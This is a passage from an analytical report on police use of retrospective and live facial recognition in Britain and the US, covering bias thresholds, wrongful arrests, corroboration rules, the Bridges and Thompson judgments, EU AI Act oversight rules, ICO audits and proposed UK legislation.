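| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Black women | 0.85 | 1.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| White men | 0.80 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Setting thresholds by group would keep every group's false positive rate at or below 1.2%, and the software would find at least 98% of the right people in each group. Compared with a threshold of 0.85 for everyone, it would correctly find more Black men and White people, but it would also produce a few more false positives for Black men and White women. The gain may be smaller in practice because the thresholds were chosen using these same volunteers' results.

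If the software wrongly gives high scores to Black women more often than to White men, the same score is weaker evidence against a Black woman than against a White man. Separate thresholds would correct for that, although a single threshold sounds fairer. Separate thresholds would also be more consistent than asking reviewers to be stricter about matches to Black women, because the software would apply them the same way in every search.

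The argument against separate thresholds is that police would be using race and sex to decide who becomes a possible suspect. The software could rate two people as equally similar to a burglar but list only one of them. Victims might also object if police missed an offender they would have found using another group's threshold.

Setting the threshold by ethnicity would also be difficult in practice, because police don't know who is in the probe image and would have to guess the person's ethnicity from what may be a blurred still. They could instead use the ethnicity listed on each custody record. This would also fit the purpose better, since the people at risk of a false match are those in the database. But records may be wrong or incomplete, and the laboratory published no separate rates for the 24 volunteers with mixed or other backgrounds.

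Six groups may also be too few, because error rates vary with age. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. With four age bands, police would need 24 thresholds, and the laboratory's test had on average only about 16 volunteers for each. Police would also have to retest the thresholds whenever the software changed. An algorithm that performs equally well for every group at one threshold would avoid these problems, so separate thresholds make most sense as a temporary measure.

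### Suspending searches until the fix is ready

Campaigners argued that police should not have used the biased software at all. After the Cognitec results came out, Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty told the Morning Star that the thousands of searches run each month raised serious questions about how many people of colour police had falsely identified. Jake Hurfurt of the privacy group Big Brother Watch argued after the Essex pause that experimental, untested, inaccurate or potentially biased surveillance had no place on the streets.

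A suspension would protect everyone the software might wrongly return, however well reviewers perform. It would also give police a stronger reason to finish the replacement quickly. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about 325,000 between December 2025 and the end of 2026. People in the custody database never agreed to the risk of being wrongly returned, and those who were may never have learned of it.

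But police would lose every correct lead too, including those that identify missing or dead people. They would have to rely more on witnesses and on officers who think they recognise someone, and both also make mistakes. Forces could also cite their record on wrongful arrests, but it is weak evidence of safety. They had reported none from these searches as of November 2025, according to documents seen by Liberty Investigates, but one followed within two months, and nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

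Essex Police showed that a force can pause live facial recognition and later resume it, although pausing one force's cameras is less disruptive than shutting down a search that forces across the UK use. Essex paused because its system detected some groups more reliably than others, even though it rarely misidentified anyone. Meanwhile, forces nationally kept using software with much larger differences in false positives between groups.

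Instead of suspending the search or leaving it unchanged, police could also have restored the higher 2024 threshold in December 2025 and lowered it only for serious crimes, where a missed offender does the most harm. At that threshold, 14% of searches still returned a possible match, which would be about 3,500 a month at the current rate. The case for this was stronger than for relying on a reminder to reviewers, because the council accepted in its own documents that the higher threshold reduced the bias, and nobody had measured whether the reminder did.

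## Requiring independent evidence before acting on a match

A better algorithm sends fewer wrong people to the reviewer, and a better review lets fewer of them through, but some will still get past both. As a safeguard, police rules treat a match as a lead that tells an investigator whom to look into, not as evidence that the person committed a crime. Under New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy, as quoted in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a match is "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". Probable cause is the level of suspicion US police need to make an arrest. In Britain, the Home Office expects the investigating officer to consider all the evidence and follow up all reasonable enquiries.

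The rule defines what a match is not, but it doesn't specify what independent evidence an officer must add before acting on one. In most of the known wrongful arrests, the failure was in what officers added to the match.

### What makes evidence independent

Corroborating evidence is useful if it would probably have come out differently for an innocent person. The software selects people because they look like the culprit, so a person it wrongly returns will look like the culprit too. Any further evidence that also depends on appearance will therefore tend to point to the same person, whether or not they are guilty.

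A photo line-up does not independently confirm a face match. The witness sees the suspect's picture among several others, often five, of people who police know are innocent. If police found the suspect through a tip-off and he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the other five do, and a witness who guessed would pick him about one time in six. If software found him by searching millions of faces, he probably looks more like the culprit than the others do, and a witness with a good memory may pick him for that reason.

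The table shows how much this matters for a suspect who is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. The percentages in the second and third columns are illustrative.

| What the investigator finds | Chance of this if guilty | Chance of this if innocent | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a suspect whom software found by his face | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Witness picks a suspect whom police found some other way | 60% | 10% | 86% |
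| Suspect's phone was near the scene | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Suspect's phone was somewhere else | 20% | 99% | 17% |

The same choice by the same witness raises the investigator's estimate of the chance of guilt from 50% to 86% in one case and only to 60% in the other, though both are recorded as "identified by a witness". Location records are usually much stronger evidence because a phone's position doesn't depend on its owner's face. But if the suspect lives beside the shop, and his phone would be near the scene 30% of the time anyway, finding it there raises the chance of guilt only to 73%.

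Other evidence commonly added to a match is weaker than it looks. A record for similar crimes is weak evidence against someone police found in a database of people they have arrested. A second officer who compares the same two pictures is only repeating the review. Recognition by someone who knows the suspect could be stronger evidence, since people are far better at recognizing familiar faces, but only if that person has not heard about the match. Even then, the person can be wrong, as Steve Talley's former wife was when she identified him as a bank robber.

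Investigators who look for evidence to support a match can find some even when the match is wrong. Suppose they make ten checks on an innocent man, and each has a 10% chance of seeming to fit. The chance that at least one fits is 65%. If they record only the checks that fit, the file will contain corroboration that means almost nothing. CaraComp describes the tendency to look for proof of what one already believes as one reason a wrong match can end in a warrant.

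Strong independent evidence, unlike careful review, can leave so few innocent suspects that the disparity between groups almost stops mattering. In the worked example, reviewers accepted 99 wrong matches for Black women and 4 for Black men. If police also ran 1,000 searches for people who were in the database, reviewers would accept about 760 correct matches in each group. If investigators proceeded whenever a witness picked the suspect from a line-up, about 40 innocent women and 2 innocent men would remain. If they proceeded only when a phone placed the suspect near the scene, about one innocent woman and probably no innocent men would remain, although the ratio would in theory still be 25 to 1. Requiring phone evidence would also rule out about 150 of the 760 correct leads in each group, unless investigators found other evidence for them.

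### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Robert Williams became a suspect when a search using a poor still from the shop's camera returned his expired licence photograph. Kashmir Hill's 2020 report in the New York Times and the lawsuit the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later brought on Williams's behalf show how the match passed from one person to the next.

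The first reviewer, an image analyst at the Michigan State Police, made a mistake in the comparison and accepted the match. She then sent it to Detroit as the rule prescribes, with a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause.

The Detroit detective who received the match was best placed to look for independent evidence. He could have tried to find out where Williams had been that evening. Williams had posted a video online while driving home from work. Instead, police put his licence photograph into a line-up of six.

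The person who picked Williams from the line-up worked for the shop's security contractor and had seen the thief only on the recording. She was comparing a photograph with the same footage the software had searched, so her choice was a third opinion on the same pictures, not an eyewitness account.

A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest warrant. The match and the identification both came from one poor still, though they looked like two pieces of evidence. According to the ACLU, the detective's request left out how bad the image was and that the witness had not been in the shop.

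Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. The next day, he held the still beside his face, and the detectives could see that he was not the man in it. Police had taken about 15 months to make this comparison, which needed no equipment, and they still held him for about 30 hours in all.

### Alvi Choudhury in Southampton

The British case was similar, but there was no line-up. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. The software matched footage of the suspect with Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. He had never been to Milton Keynes.

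White's BBC report, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, describes police finding a picture of Choudhury on the Police National Database that they thought matched the footage. Police therefore seem to have carried out the visual check that the Home Office relies on to protect people from the software's bias, and to have reached the wrong answer.

The next safeguard was corroboration. The burglary was in Milton Keynes, a city with which Choudhury had no connection, and the distance alone should have prompted someone to ask what linked him to it. A link would have been real evidence, so the lack of one was a reason to pause. According to *Automated facial recognition software*, published by Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers acting for him, the mistaken match prompted the arrest.

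Officers handcuffed Choudhury at home on 7 January 2026, held him for nearly ten hours and released him without charge at two in the morning. He told the BBC that officers laughed at how little he resembled the suspect and said he should not have been in custody. This is his own account, and he is claiming damages. If it is accurate, the officers who met him saw the mistake at once, but somebody else had already decided to arrest him.

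### Evidence that existed before the arrest

In several American cases, the evidence that cleared the suspect already existed at the time of the arrest. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over public lewdness in Manhattan, after a facial recognition search returned his picture and the victim then picked him from a line-up. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* includes his statement that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in jail. According to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*, the charges ended in July, after phone data indicated that he had been elsewhere.

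A phone company's records can take time and a court order to obtain, but a description of the suspect's height was presumably in the file from the start, and an eight-inch difference is hard to explain away. The NYPD says it does not arrest people solely because of a match. That can be true of this case because the line-up came between the match and the arrest. But a rule against arresting people "solely" because of a match is weak, since almost any additional evidence satisfies it.

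The suspect suffered much more in the Fargo case, which drew wide attention in March 2026. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when a face match led them to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. She spent 108 days in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota, and nearly six months in custody altogether. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The Fargo police acknowledged errors but attributed part of the problem to relying on a face recognition result from the neighbouring force in West Fargo. Their explanation shows how a lead can come to seem more certain when it passes between forces, because the people who act on it may know less about its weaknesses than the people who produced it.

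In the Jacksonville case, software gave a 93% match between a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a restaurant and Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away in Fort Myers, Florida. Witnesses picked Dillon from a line-up, police arrested him, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The 93% score measures how similar the two pictures are, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect.

### What the police inspectors found

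Individual cases cannot show how often investigators skip corroboration. The inspection that the Home Office requested in December 2025 gives a better indication. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny quotes the report's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found blurred and crowded probe images, which made these problems worse because matches from the poorest images most need corroboration.

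The problem may be uncommon, and "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are too vague to show how often it occurs. But in the year to March 2026, about 215,000 searches returned at least one possible match. If officers relied too heavily on the result in only one in a thousand of those searches, about 215 investigations a year would be affected.

The timing also gives reason to doubt the Home Office's confidence. Police had reissued their guidance by December 2025, and the Home Office said in its *Summary* that it expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026. Inspectors may have looked at some older cases, but investigators who were unaware of the rule in 2026 had either not received the reissued guidance or not taken it in.

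Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, called for a clearer statutory framework, stronger national standards, and better governance and oversight. According to the report, current legislation has fallen behind the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards the public needs. National standards could help most if they defined independent evidence, because an investigator who knows that a match is "only intelligence" may still think a line-up is conclusive. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to responsible use and were pleased that inspectors had recognised the technology's possibilities.

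In 2025, the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. That would solve some crimes that police would otherwise abandon. But a case that is about to close usually has no other leads, and so no evidence to support or contradict a match. A force that follows this advice needs to set aside time for corroboration as well as for searches.

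### The New York audit

New York requires a supervisor to review a search, so auditors can count the searches done without review. CaraComp reports that the NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without that review. The city's Department of Investigation, which oversees the police through an inspector general, made 17 recommendations.

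In a letter of 25 August 2025, *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the inspector general to investigate whether the NYPD's Intelligence Division had obtained the required approvals when it ran facial recognition searches outside the police unit responsible for them. It also asked which image databases the division used and whether other city agencies searched on its behalf. According to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*, the department said it does not use the technology to establish probable cause or make an arrest. The February 2026 version of the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition*, added a description of its photo repository.

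The roughly 8,700 unreviewed analyses did not necessarily produce wrong matches. Most may have led to no further action, and the coverage of the audit names nobody harmed by them. A supervisor's signature would not have been independent evidence either, since a supervisor who only looks at the two faces adds an opinion likely to share the first reviewer's errors. But a supervisor who also checks the rest of the file could stop an arrest like that of Trevis Williams by comparing two heights, which takes no skill with faces.

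Investigators had also broken department policy by using public photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for the person they were looking for. Such a search returns people who look like the celebrity, so even a perfect match would show only that the candidate and the person sought both resemble that celebrity, however carefully an operator reviewed the candidate list.

Police forces often respond to a wrongful arrest by saying that their policy already forbids what happened. The audit is a reason not to accept this without compliance figures. New York's written rule required only a supervisor's attention, yet one division failed to follow it in thousands of analyses.

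### Detroit's settlement

Detroit had tried an extra review before it adopted rules about evidence. From 2019, its policy required a second analyst and a supervisor to agree with a match, and limited searches to serious crimes. In February 2023, police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The search had returned an old custody photograph of her, and the victim had picked her picture from a line-up.

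Williams, Woodruff and Michael Oliver were all Black, and someone wrongly picked each of them from a line-up after a face match. Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They must have independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they show a witness the suspect's photograph.

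The order of these steps matters. If police hold the line-up first, the witness's choice can make later coincidences look convincing, and the witness may come to remember the suspect's face as the culprit's. Requiring other evidence first also makes the line-up more useful, because fewer innocent lookalikes are put in it as suspects.

The settlement also requires training on the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it is stronger than guidance, which a police force can reissue or ignore.

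There is much less evidence of compliance. Detroit police report how often they search, but those counts don't show whether a detective had independent evidence before arranging a line-up. Somebody outside the investigation would have to read a sample of case files and check the dates. If no new wrongful arrests were reported, that would be encouraging but inconclusive, since Williams's arrest became public only because he pursued it.

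Police can fairly object to such a strict rule because a face is sometimes all they have, and waiting can be dangerous. The Home Office cites Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched for his face in camera footage and arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence. If police could never act before other evidence arrived, a man like him could stay free for longer.

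But urgency does not explain the other arrests. Police took about 15 months to arrest Robert Williams, and a day of enquiries would not have made a burglar in Milton Keynes harder to find. A rule could allow faster action when someone is in immediate danger, if the officer records the reason and a senior officer approves it. In less urgent cases, police could first check the suspect's height, address and movements, or invite the person to an interview and ask for an alibi before deciding whether to arrest them. This would warn some guilty people, but it would also have kept most of the people named here out of a cell.

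### Records of what police checked

These rules can work only if police record what happened. According to CaraComp, HMICFRS found that police do not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data regulator audited police use and found better compliance in live face recognition than in retrospective searches. The regulator called for clear records of what personal information police use, where it comes from and whom they share it with.

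A useful record would keep the probe image, the whole candidate list and the name of each person who accepted the match. It would also list every check on the suspect, including those that did not support the match, which would expose an investigator who made ten checks and reported only the one that did. In Robert Williams's case, a magistrate could have seen from the full candidate list that the software had not returned his current licence photograph.

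A suspect's absence from a list can also have a technical cause. Computer Weekly reports on a review that found a sizeable portion of Police Scotland's custody images could not be searched through the Police National Database, because a software fault had saved them at too small a size. If the real burglar's photograph is one of these, the search can only return other people, and nothing on the screen shows that the photograph was left out.

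### People whom police investigate and clear

Even if police followed the strictest version of these rules and never arrested an innocent person because of a match, 99 innocent Black women and 4 innocent Black men in the worked example would still become suspects before other evidence cleared them. To rule them out, officers might obtain their phone records, question their employers or visit their homes. Most would never know that a match had made them suspects. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said of the missing logs that people could wrongly become suspects without realising why.

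Being investigated is a lighter burden than a night in a cell, and any method of finding suspects places it on some innocent people. The problem is that a biased system places it on some groups more than others. Requiring independent evidence cannot change who is matched, because investigators look for that evidence only after the search has returned a match.

Some people are also easier to clear than others. Phone data helped clear Trevis Williams, and bank records helped clear Angela Lipps. Somebody who lives alone, pays in cash and left their phone at home may have no proof of where they were 15 months ago. Requiring police to have evidence of guilt is fairer to people without such records than a rule based on whether the suspect has an alibi.

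The risk of being wrongly suspected also depends on whose pictures police hold. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police could not lawfully treat images of unconvicted people the same way as those of convicted people. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that Tony Eastaugh, the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, warned that face searches could still use millions of unlawfully retained images. HMICFRS again found custody photographs that forces should have deleted. Deleting these images would protect innocent people from becoming suspects in the first place, which corroboration cannot do.

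Officers also choose whom to scan. According to figures that the Guardian obtained and Bot Mutiny summarises, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police selected for checks with the phone app in 2025, but about 7% of the population. Per head, officers selected them about four times as often as everyone else. The figures do not explain the difference, which could reflect where officers patrol or whom they stop, as well as prejudice. Even if the software had the same error rate for every group, a person scanned four times as often would face four times as many chances of a false match.

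## Whether a human check satisfies the law

Police forces present human review as a protection for the public and have relied on it in court. In the leading UK ruling, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that officers' checks on each match did not meet the force's legal duty to consider discrimination.

### The "human failsafe" in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near two live facial recognition deployments by South Wales Police, in December 2017 and March 2018, but was not on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal's press summary of *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) estimates that the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments.

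One of his complaints was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. The duty covers retrospective searches as well as live ones.

The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, rejected the complaint in 2019. It called the officer's check "an important failsafe", because police took no step against anyone until an officer had reviewed the match and agreed with it. It also noted that Bridges' expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had given no opinion on whether such a check could correct any bias. In effect, the court expected Bridges, not the force, to provide evidence on whether the check worked.

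The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. At least two people, one of them a police officer, had to accept a match before police intervened, but the judges gave three reasons why this did not satisfy the duty. The duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions, not what it decides, so a later safeguard can't replace an enquiry the force should have made beforehand. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. And the force could not learn whether its software was biased by checking alerts one at a time, which was the point of Bridges' complaint.

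The force did offer some statistics. An officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias by gender or ethnicity.

| People who triggered an alert | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

The court found this evidence insufficient because nobody knew how many men and women, or people of each ethnicity, had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. A larger share of alerts were wrong for women than for men, but without those numbers this doesn't establish that the system was biased against women. If equal numbers of men and women had walked past, a woman would have been less likely than a man to trigger a false alert, since 84 women and 124 men did so.

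The force could not have counted the passers-by, because the system deleted their data almost at once to protect their privacy. The judges accepted this but replied that the software might still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested". The manufacturer described its training data in general terms and withheld the details as commercially sensitive. The court thought this secrecy might be understandable, but it left the force unable to discharge a duty that it could not delegate to the manufacturer.

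The court did not find that the software was biased, and it did not need to. A force that relies on human review must be able to show that it took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased before using it, and that it has kept the question under consideration since. This also applies to a trial of the software, and the judges thought it might be even more important to gather this information before or during one.

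Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe *Bridges* as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm for discrimination. The court put the first burden on the police, who have the software and can commission a test.

### Applying Bridges to a known bias

The ruling does not bar police from using biased software. A public body that has rigorously considered the effect on equality can decide how much weight to give it. A force could therefore test its software, find a bias, consider it seriously and lawfully keep using the software, at least as far as this duty is concerned.

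That makes the search of the Police National Database a harder case than Bridges. South Wales Police had not asked whether its software was biased, whereas police chiefs have known about the bias in the national search since 2024. According to the Home Office, they carried on because trained people check the results. If that is how they justify the risk, they should arguably have made reasonable enquiries into whether the checks work. This follows naturally from the court's insistence in Bridges that a public body seek out relevant information it lacks, although the court did not decide the point.

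The court said the duty "does not require the impossible", but testing reviewers is feasible. Showing a low error rate for each of six groups would take a number of seeded searches equal to about 7% of one month's searches.

In a claim of indirect discrimination, a court would instead ask whether a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and whether the public body can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Because outcomes would matter, evidence that reviewers removed nearly all the wrong matches could help a police force defend itself. An assurance that reviewers are careful would be much weaker evidence, since careful reviewers in the worked example still left 99 Black women and 4 Black men wrongly identified.

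### What the Thompson judgment left open

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system matched him to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Brothers can look similar enough to mislead both the software and the officer reviewing the alert.

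Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The court found that the policy limited that freedom sufficiently, because it allowed only three kinds of deployment and set rules for watchlists and authorisation.

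The claimants did not bring a claim under the equality duty. They raised concerns about the effect on ethnic minorities, but the arguments and evidence presented did not persuade the judges that these concerns made the policy unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity and adds that the court did not decide whether any particular deployment was proportionate. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

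The judgment therefore leaves the ruling on the human failsafe untouched. Yet the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says, after describing the victory, that "crucially" trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. The force reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and none of the alerts led to an arrest. That is a very low number, and it is better evidence than the assurance about review. But Thompson was stopped and not arrested, so a count of arrests leaves out people with experiences like his.

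Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a commentary from a barristers' blog, notes that the Metropolitan Police had the advantage of reading Bridges first. The force also obtained a pause in the case to finish revising its policy. The commentary predicts that discrimination will be "fertile ground" for future claims if claimants bring proper evidence. Reviewers' measured error rates, separated by group, would be evidence of this kind and could help either side.

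### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on human review. They offer a standard for judging checks by police in Britain, although the Act doesn't bind them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

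An organisation could make every reviewer aware of automation bias and still have reviewers who accept many false matches. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance without their active involvement, as police do when they search for a face from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

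A second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, so how much it helps depends on what "separately" means in practice. The Act does not expressly require the second reviewer to work without knowing the first one's answer, although a blind review would fit the word "separately" best.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore exempt its police while a private company using similar software still had to comply. Police would still need to meet the rest of Article 14.

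For retrospective searches, Article 26 also bars police from basing a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. This is a legal version of the rule that a match is only a lead, and it has the same weakness if police can satisfy it by adding a line-up.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for this category of system. There is no case law on them yet. The Act's separate restrictions on live police use of face recognition in public places already apply and prohibit most such use.

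### Meaningful human involvement

UK data protection law restricts some decisions made without a person taking part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, with a separate version for the police in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The restrictions apply if such a decision has an adverse legal effect on the person, such as an arrest, or a similarly significant one. They are tighter for decisions that use sensitive information, including the biometric data that software extracts from a face.

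Under the ICO's long-standing guidance on automated decisions, human involvement is meaningful only if reviewers do more than make a token gesture or routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside other information.

This test concerns the reviewer's part in the decision and sets no maximum error rate. A reviewer who confirms every match within seconds would probably fail it. If the reviewer examines each face, has the power to reject matches and rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones, the check would probably pass, even if many innocent people still came under suspicion.

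A meaningful check takes a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions, but the organisation must still comply with the rest of data protection law. When announcing its first audit of police face recognition, the ICO (2025) said that any use of people's facial images must be lawful, fair and proportionate. In Bridges, the force also lost on its data protection impact assessment, the document in which an organisation sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. The court found the assessment deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.

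Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could require tested reviewers or a blind second check, or declare that a cursory check is enough.

### What the Information Commissioner's auditors found

In 2025 and 2026 the ICO audited five forces: South Wales, Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire and the Metropolitan Police. According to the *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*, the matters to be examined included whether the design of retrospective search "meets expectations of fairness and accuracy". The auditors also watched officers use the phone app, but gave informal feedback instead of recommendations because the pilot was so new.

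5 Essex's *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from a barristers' chambers, counts human oversight of live face recognition as a strength. It calls for better documentation, and for better training to make sure staff understand their legal and ethical responsibilities. Understanding those responsibilities is useful, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell two similar-looking strangers apart.

The ICO audited Leicestershire's police force and that of Essex, which had already paused its live cameras over possible bias. It again found room to improve staff training, and it went further on testing. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO tells all forces to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes, whether these arise from the technology, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. This brings the data regulator close to what the Court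 of Appeal asked of forces six years earlier. The ICO does not list an operator's judgement as a possible source of bias, although a test of outcomes could include it if the force measured who remained under suspicion after the operator's review.

By August 2026 the ICO had findings from all five forces. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that compliance was inconsistent and that the regulator wanted "significant improvements". Forces needed to give staff training and senior oversight, make sure their systems were accurate, and take steps to reduce the risk of bias. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, forces met the expected standards in some areas. These findings cover the five forces together, so they do not show how well the Metropolitan Police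 trains its operators or checks for bias.

The audits are weaker evidence that human review works than they seem. They show whether a force has assigned reviewers, trained them and kept records, but not how often those reviewers reject matches. A force could satisfy an auditor on all these points even if its reviewers accepted one lookalike in five. The ICO's self-described "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police had not revealed the bias in the national search either.

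### The November 2026 proposals

The government opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025, on the same day it published the test of the Cognitec software. The Home Office published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The government intends to create specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a single independent oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

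The Home Office promised to make clear that facial recognition technology must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new body could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology, but only in extreme cases of non-compliance. A statutory code of practice would set rules for all forces.

Compulsory testing would make the enquiry that Bridges required a clearer obligation, which a force could not meet by citing its officers' checks. But a force could still use a system that tested badly. Police kept using the national search after independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory showed a large bias. The new law would prevent this only if it also limited how much error or disparity is acceptable, or let the oversight body set a limit.

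The announcement sets no standard for human reviewers. It mentions their role only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision". The code of practice could set a standard by requiring forces to select reviewers by ability and to measure what they miss. Or it could require only that a trained officer looks at each match, which forces say they already do.

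William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards Parliament will put in the law and which it will leave to the code, how national operational standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough resources. He had seen practice differ between police forces at recent live deployments. If reviewers' work varies as much, a national promise that "a trained officer checks" would mean very different levels of protection from one force to another.

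### Green's critique and Gikay's defence

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies calling for human oversight of algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems by giving false reassurance. He also argues that they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a bad system onto the frontline staff who operate it.

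Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve that justification.

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans and moratoria deprive police of an effective tool and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to design safeguards, including those against bias. He points out that over several years of using the technology, police commissioned two independent audits of whether it treats groups equally, and arrested more than 900 wanted people in a single year. He also proposes an independent regulator, outside authorisation for some deployments and a single route for complaints and redress.

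Bridges gives Green a good example, because the Divisional Court treated the officer's check as a reason to worry less about the software when nobody had shown that the check could correct a bias. The Home Office reasoned similarly in December 2025. But the Court of Appeal refused to accept the check in place of an enquiry, so a legal system can value human review without letting it excuse other failings. Green's claim about human ability is also too sweeping for face matching. Even untrained volunteers rejected most of the software's wrong matches, which would spare many innocent people, although it is not enough to equalise the risk.

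Bridges poses a difficulty for Gikay's argument. South Wales Police had used live face recognition for years under officers' supervision, but could not tell from its statistics whether the software was biased, because it had not kept the crowd's data. The useful evidence on bias came from tests in which researchers knew everyone's identity, such as those with volunteers and actors. Police could run such tests during a moratorium on operational use. Arrest figures show a benefit but provide little information about the people wrongly stopped.

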